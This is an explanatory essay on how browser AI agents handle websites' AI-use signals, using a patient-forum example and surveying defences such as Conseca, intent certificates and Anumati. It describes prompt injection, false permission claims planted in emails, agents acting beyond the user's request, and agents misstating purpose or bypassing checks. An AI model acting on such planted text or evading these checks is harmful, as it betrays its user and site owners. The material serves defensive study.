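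### Where the three views disagree

The first four steps establish facts about the operator's plans and the site's wishes. People who hold any of the three views could accept these steps, although on the tool view the agent collects signals mainly to inform its user. Their disagreement begins at step 5.

| | Defer to the site | Act as the user's tool | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated preference (step 5) | Go ahead with uses that have little lasting effect; ask before training | Go ahead with the user's task and nothing else | Go ahead if the use fits what the people who wrote the page expected |
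| The site has refused (step 6) | Stop unless a recognized reason applies | Go ahead with the user's task, since the request is reason enough | Weigh the refusal with the writers' expectations and the reasons for the use |
| The site has agreed | Go ahead | Go ahead with the user's task and nothing else | Stop if the use would still betray the writers' expectations |

Given the last row, an agent that judges by context can't skip from a permission straight to step 7, because it also has to consider people who never wrote a signal.

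### The browser agent at the patient forum

Suppose the user pastes the address of a thread and asks for a summary of what people say about the medicine. The operator's list contains four purposes: writing the summary, keeping a copy for 30 days in case of software errors, saving passages in the assistant's long-term memory, and training future models on the conversation.

The agent finds the forum's line, "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". No path rule covers the thread, and the terms of service don't mention AI, so nothing conflicts with it.

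The forum has refused training. The error copy fits no category as long as nobody gives it to a generative model. The saved passages are harder to classify, but feeding them to the assistant's model next month to answer a different question looks like AI Use, since the user supplied the address for one summary and may not remember the thread. How the summary is classified depends on issue 249. If giving an address counts as providing the page, the forum has stated no preference about the summary; otherwise, the forum has refused that use.

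The agent can't wait for the working group's answer, but it can check whether that answer would change what it does. It would not on the tool view, where the agent mentions the forum's refusal and writes the summary if the user still wants it. An agent that judges by context could also write the summary under either reading, though the 30-day copy is a reason not to.

Deference is the only view on which issue 249 might matter. If the forum has refused the summary, the agent stops unless the user has a recognized reason, such as being unable to read the thread without help. If the forum has technically stated no preference, one summary does little lasting harm, but an agent that defers to the owners' wishes and not just to the standard's wording would also stop, because the owners wrote "ai-use=n" to prevent AI-written answers. It could explain why it hasn't written a summary and leave the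 thread open in the browser for the user to read.

On all three views, the thread should stay out of training. The forum has refused that use, the user's request doesn't cover the operator's own projects, and the patients didn't write their posts for a model developer. So if the operator can't exclude an individual conversation from its training data, the agent shouldn't bring the thread into the conversation, even for a user who is entitled to a summary.

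### What authority a web page has

AI companies have good reason to stop their models from obeying web pages, because an attacker can plant text in a page or an email to make an agent act against its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection. A website's signal about permitted purposes reaches the agent from the same kind of source, so an operator has to explain why the agent should pay attention to the signal and not to the attacker's text.

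OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "Chain of Command" resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by giving each instruction a level of authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the February 2025 version, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Text from a web page counts as untrusted text, so it has the lowest authority.

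OpenAI revised the chain of command on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so web text probably still ranks last. Anthropic similarly tells Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders in their own right.

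An agent can use the information in a text without being obliged to obey it. A shop's opening hours don't command anyone, but a sensible assistant won't send its user there when the shop is closed. Likewise, an agent that reads "ai-use=n" learns that the forum's owners object to AI-written answers. Whether the objection changes the agent's behavior depends on the people with authority over it. The operator can adopt a policy of honoring such signals, or the user can ask the agent to respect them.

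OpenAI's revised Spec may give its models some reason of their own to consider a site's wishes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company added a default on following relevant social norms, and that its value of "care" includes considering the circumstances of those affected. The forum's members and owners are affected by what an agent does with their threads. But people have not settled the norms for AI summaries, so a general instruction to follow norms does not resolve the hard cases.

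A site's permission has no more authority than its refusal. If a forum allows agents to post replies, it no longer objects to them, but an agent should still post only if its user wants a reply. The safe rule is that a site's text may limit what an agent does for its user but never expand it.

#### False permissions

False claims about permission can mislead an agent that trusts what it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should act on the approval if it is real, but if somebody invented it, the email has given the agent a false value for the transmission principle, the condition under which the refund would be appropriate.

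Anyone can post on the patient forum, so a member could write that the administrators have licensed every thread for AI training. The claim would appear on the forum's own pages, among real announcements. An agent should therefore accept permissions only from places the owner controls, such as robots.txt or the HTTP headers, and should fetch them directly from the site.

To measure how well models handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one of them claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. In one test, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version trained to resist prompt injections did worse, replying to 88.2% and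 85.1%, respectively.

The false claim made only a small difference in both models. Mostly they ignored how little the user had asked for, and making them more suspicious of strangers' emails would not fix that. Two prompt-injection detectors did little better than chance at telling the paired emails apart, because neither email looked like an attack.

A rule against believing any claim of permission would make the agent refuse some permitted uses, since the forum might really have sold a license. But permissions on the web are easier to check than the department head's approval, because the operator can ask the forum or keep its own list of licenses.

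The format of a signal also affects the risk. If ordinary code reads "ai-use=n" and gives the model only the value, an attacker can't hide an instruction in the signal. Terms of service written in prose lack that protection, because a model has to read them to interpret them.

### Checks before the agent acts

An agent's operator can also put checks outside the model, so that a model that misjudges a page can't act on its mistake.

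The agent-permissions.json file proposed by Marro and colleagues is one source of rules for such checks. A site places it at a standard address, and it can link to a different version from a particular page. Most of its rules combine an action with part of a page. The patient forum could use this one to require a person's approval before an agent posts a reply:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post-reply",
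  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The "selector" identifies the reply button the way web designers identify parts of a page when setting colors and fonts. Other modifiers can limit how often an agent does something, for example to ten posts an hour.

Agents usually control a browser through a separate program, which can check the file before passing on each click. If the rule forbids the click, the program blocks it, even if the model would not have followed the rule itself. An agent that could reach the server without going through the program might get around the check.

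The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to members. The agent's software adds these to the model's prompt, where they may influence the model's behavior but can't guarantee that it complies. Because a malicious site could use the guidelines for prompt injection, Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted input. They have built a library that applies the rules and a tool that helps site owners write them. These prototypes show that the file is practical, but they don't show how often agents would comply.

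Even if agents complied fully, the forum's main objection would remain. Its owners could use the file to stop agents from reading part of a page, but they couldn't allow reading for search and refuse it for summaries. Marro and colleagues leave such limits on purpose to AIPREF and similar signals.

#### A policy for each task

Other designs start from the user's request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a prototype in which a language model writes a short policy for each task before the agent begins. The model receives the request and information the developer trusts, such as a list of the user's folders, but no emails or web pages. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy may let it write only to work addresses and forbid it to delete anything.

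The prototype completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 for the same agent without a policy. An agent under a fixed ban on changing anything completed none. When the researchers planted an email asking for security messages to be forwarded, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails. Completing two fewer tasks on average is a modest sacrifice for that protection, though the researchers invented both the tasks and the mailboxes.

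Conseca's main defense is to keep text from the web away from the model that writes the policy. This would also keep out a site's limits, such as the forum's refusal of AI Use. A developer could solve this by having ordinary code read the signal and pass only the category and its value to the model.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tie an agent's tools to the user's request with a short-lived certificate. A server between the agent and its tools works out from the user's message which kinds of action the user wants, on which items and within what limits. It hides tools the request doesn't require and checks each remaining action against the certificate. Text from attachments or web pages can't add anything to the certificate.

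For the browser agent at the patient forum, the certificate might cover reading and summarizing one thread. The server would then stop the agent from opening a member's other posts for background or from exporting the thread to a file. The forum's refusals could narrow the certificate further.

Zhu and Wang tested three open models in 198 trials with ambiguous requests or attempts to mislead the agent. The system completed no unsafe actions, but in 40 trials it accepted an unsafe draft for a person to review. The lack of completed unsafe actions looks less impressive because the system completed almost nothing. In 108 trials with ordinary requests, it finished none without review and produced a draft in only 36.

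The certificates were often too vague. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73–85% of cases, but the exact items it should cover in only 18–58%. Rescoring the recorded trials with stricter limits eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts, but it also cut the share of ordinary requests that produced a draft from 33% to 14%. Purpose limits would face the same difficulty, because a model may recognize that a user wants a summary and still fail to work out which pages the request covers and how long the agent may keep them.

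### Proof for the site

The forum's administrators can't see a certificate inside the operator's system, so they can't tell whether a visitor is one patient's agent or a scraper pretending to be one.

South and colleagues propose that agents carry proof of who sent them. Their design extends the protocols that people already use to sign in to one service through another, or to let an app read their calendar. The agent would present three digital tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent. The third, signed by the user, authorizes the agent to act. It can include a goal, limits and an expiry date, and the user could revoke it.

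With such tokens, the forum could admit agents that act for a person and turn away bulk crawlers, even if both use ordinary browsers. It could also stop an agent from posting if its token covers only reading. But the token shows only what the user authorized. If the stated goal is "summarize one thread", the forum can verify the signature but can't tell whether the operator will store a copy of the thread.

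Requiring proof of identity would also reduce privacy on a site about illness. People can now read the forum without giving their names, and a question about a rare disease may reveal a diagnosis. The forum should ask an agent to prove only that it acts for a real person. South and colleagues discuss credentials that disclose only selected facts, which might let the agent do this without naming the person.

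#### Proof of adherence

Kadaboina's Anumati system records whether an agent keeps to terms after accepting them, whereas an ordinary click on "I agree" proves only acceptance. It is designed for agents that use each other's services, but a website could offer its content through such a service.

The service publishes its terms as separate, machine-readable clauses. Before using the service, the agent must record whether it understands and accepts each clause. If it disputes one, the service withholds the functions that clause governs. Before each action, the agent records the relevant clause, its decision and its reasons. It must review the terms again if the service changes them, or if the agent's own model or tools change.

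These clauses can cover uses that are never visible to the site, such as storing results, combining them or sharing them with a third party. In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted terms that limited storage and prohibited both behavioral profiling and sharing with third parties. The check blocked the agent when it then tried to request an analysis for profiling, but allowed a second request for statistical analysis. The checks on the records took well under a thousandth of a second, not counting network time or the time to verify signatures.

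A basic weakness of the demonstration is that the marketing agent stated its own purpose each time. If it had described the profiling as statistical analysis, the check would presumably have let it through. Kadaboina acknowledges that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it, but argues that the false record would make bad faith easier to prove. That is a fair point for companies that have a contract and can demand each other's records in court. The record would help a small forum much less, because the forum would first need a reason to suspect the agent.

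### When the page leaves the site

When the assistant fetches a thread, the forum's log records only that one request. The operator may then copy the text to a cache, an error log, the assistant's memory and a training set without sending the forum another request. To keep its promises, the operator has to store the limits with every copy.

Each copy would need a label recording the page's address, the date, the signals in force and the purposes that passed the agent's checks. Any program that later used the copy would have to read the label first. If a training team gathered old conversations in March, its software would find the December label on the forum thread and leave the thread out.

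Labels are easy to attach to a whole page but much harder to keep on what an agent makes from it. The summary repeats what patients wrote, so an operator that deletes the thread and trains on the summary has still used their posts. The assistant's memory may hold one sentence about hair loss with no record of its source. Under the strictest solution, everything an agent writes would inherit the limits of every page it used. An answer drawn from 20 sites' pages would then be unavailable for training if even one site had refused. Operators would lose a lot of data, but any looser rule requires someone to decide how much of a page's content remains in a sentence.

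Some software already tracks data in a similar way for security. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe CaMeL, a system that follows untrusted inputs through an agent's program and uses rules about them to allow or block actions. An operator could track purposes with the same technique, so that text marked "this answer only" could reach the user but not the assistant's memory. The tracking would stop when the text left that program, unless the next program also read the labels.

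The site's limits may change too. If the forum starts prohibiting AI training a month after an operator copies its threads, a label made at the time of copying will be out of date. Operators should check the current signal before any major new use, especially training, because updating a label afterward can't remove a thread's influence from a trained model.

The proposals differ in how much they help with later uses:

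| Proposal | What it controls | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Actions on the page | None |
| Conseca | Actions during one task | Can stop the agent from saving or sending text, but doesn't label copies |
| Intent certificates | Tools and actions for one request | Can block an export until the certificate expires, but doesn't label copies |
| Authenticated delegation | Who may act for whom, and within what limits | None directly, though it gives the site someone to hold responsible |
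| Anumati | Actions covered by agreed terms, including storage and sharing | Covers later uses that the agent records; the site can't tell whether it recorded them all |

Anumati comes closest because its terms apply after the fetch. One optional safeguard, storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record on an outside ledger, would reveal whether anyone had altered the record afterward, but not whether it was false from the start. Kadaboina also mentions cryptographic proofs that an agent had processed a clause, which are possible in theory but would take a lot of computation. Such a proof would show that the agent had read the rule against training, but the operator could still break the rule.

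The most dependable protection is to keep less data. If the browser agent's operator deletes the thread and everything derived from it once the user has the summary, the operator has nothing left to label. The user's copy of the summary would remain, and the operator would have to exclude that conversation from training. The forum can't verify deletion any more easily than any other promise, but the operator has far fewer systems to get right, and an auditor has far fewer to inspect.

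A site's operator could look for evidence of misuse by planting a unique phrase in a page and later testing whether a chatbot can complete it. If it can, somebody probably trained on the page, but a failure is almost no evidence of the opposite, because models memorize so little of their training data. A patient forum also shouldn't plant invented statements that sick people might believe.

An outside audit would provide much stronger evidence. The auditor could choose a random sample of pages the operator had fetched from sites that refuse training, then search the operator's training sets for those pages and for summaries made from them. No site can do this by itself. The operator would have to open its systems to the auditor, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it.
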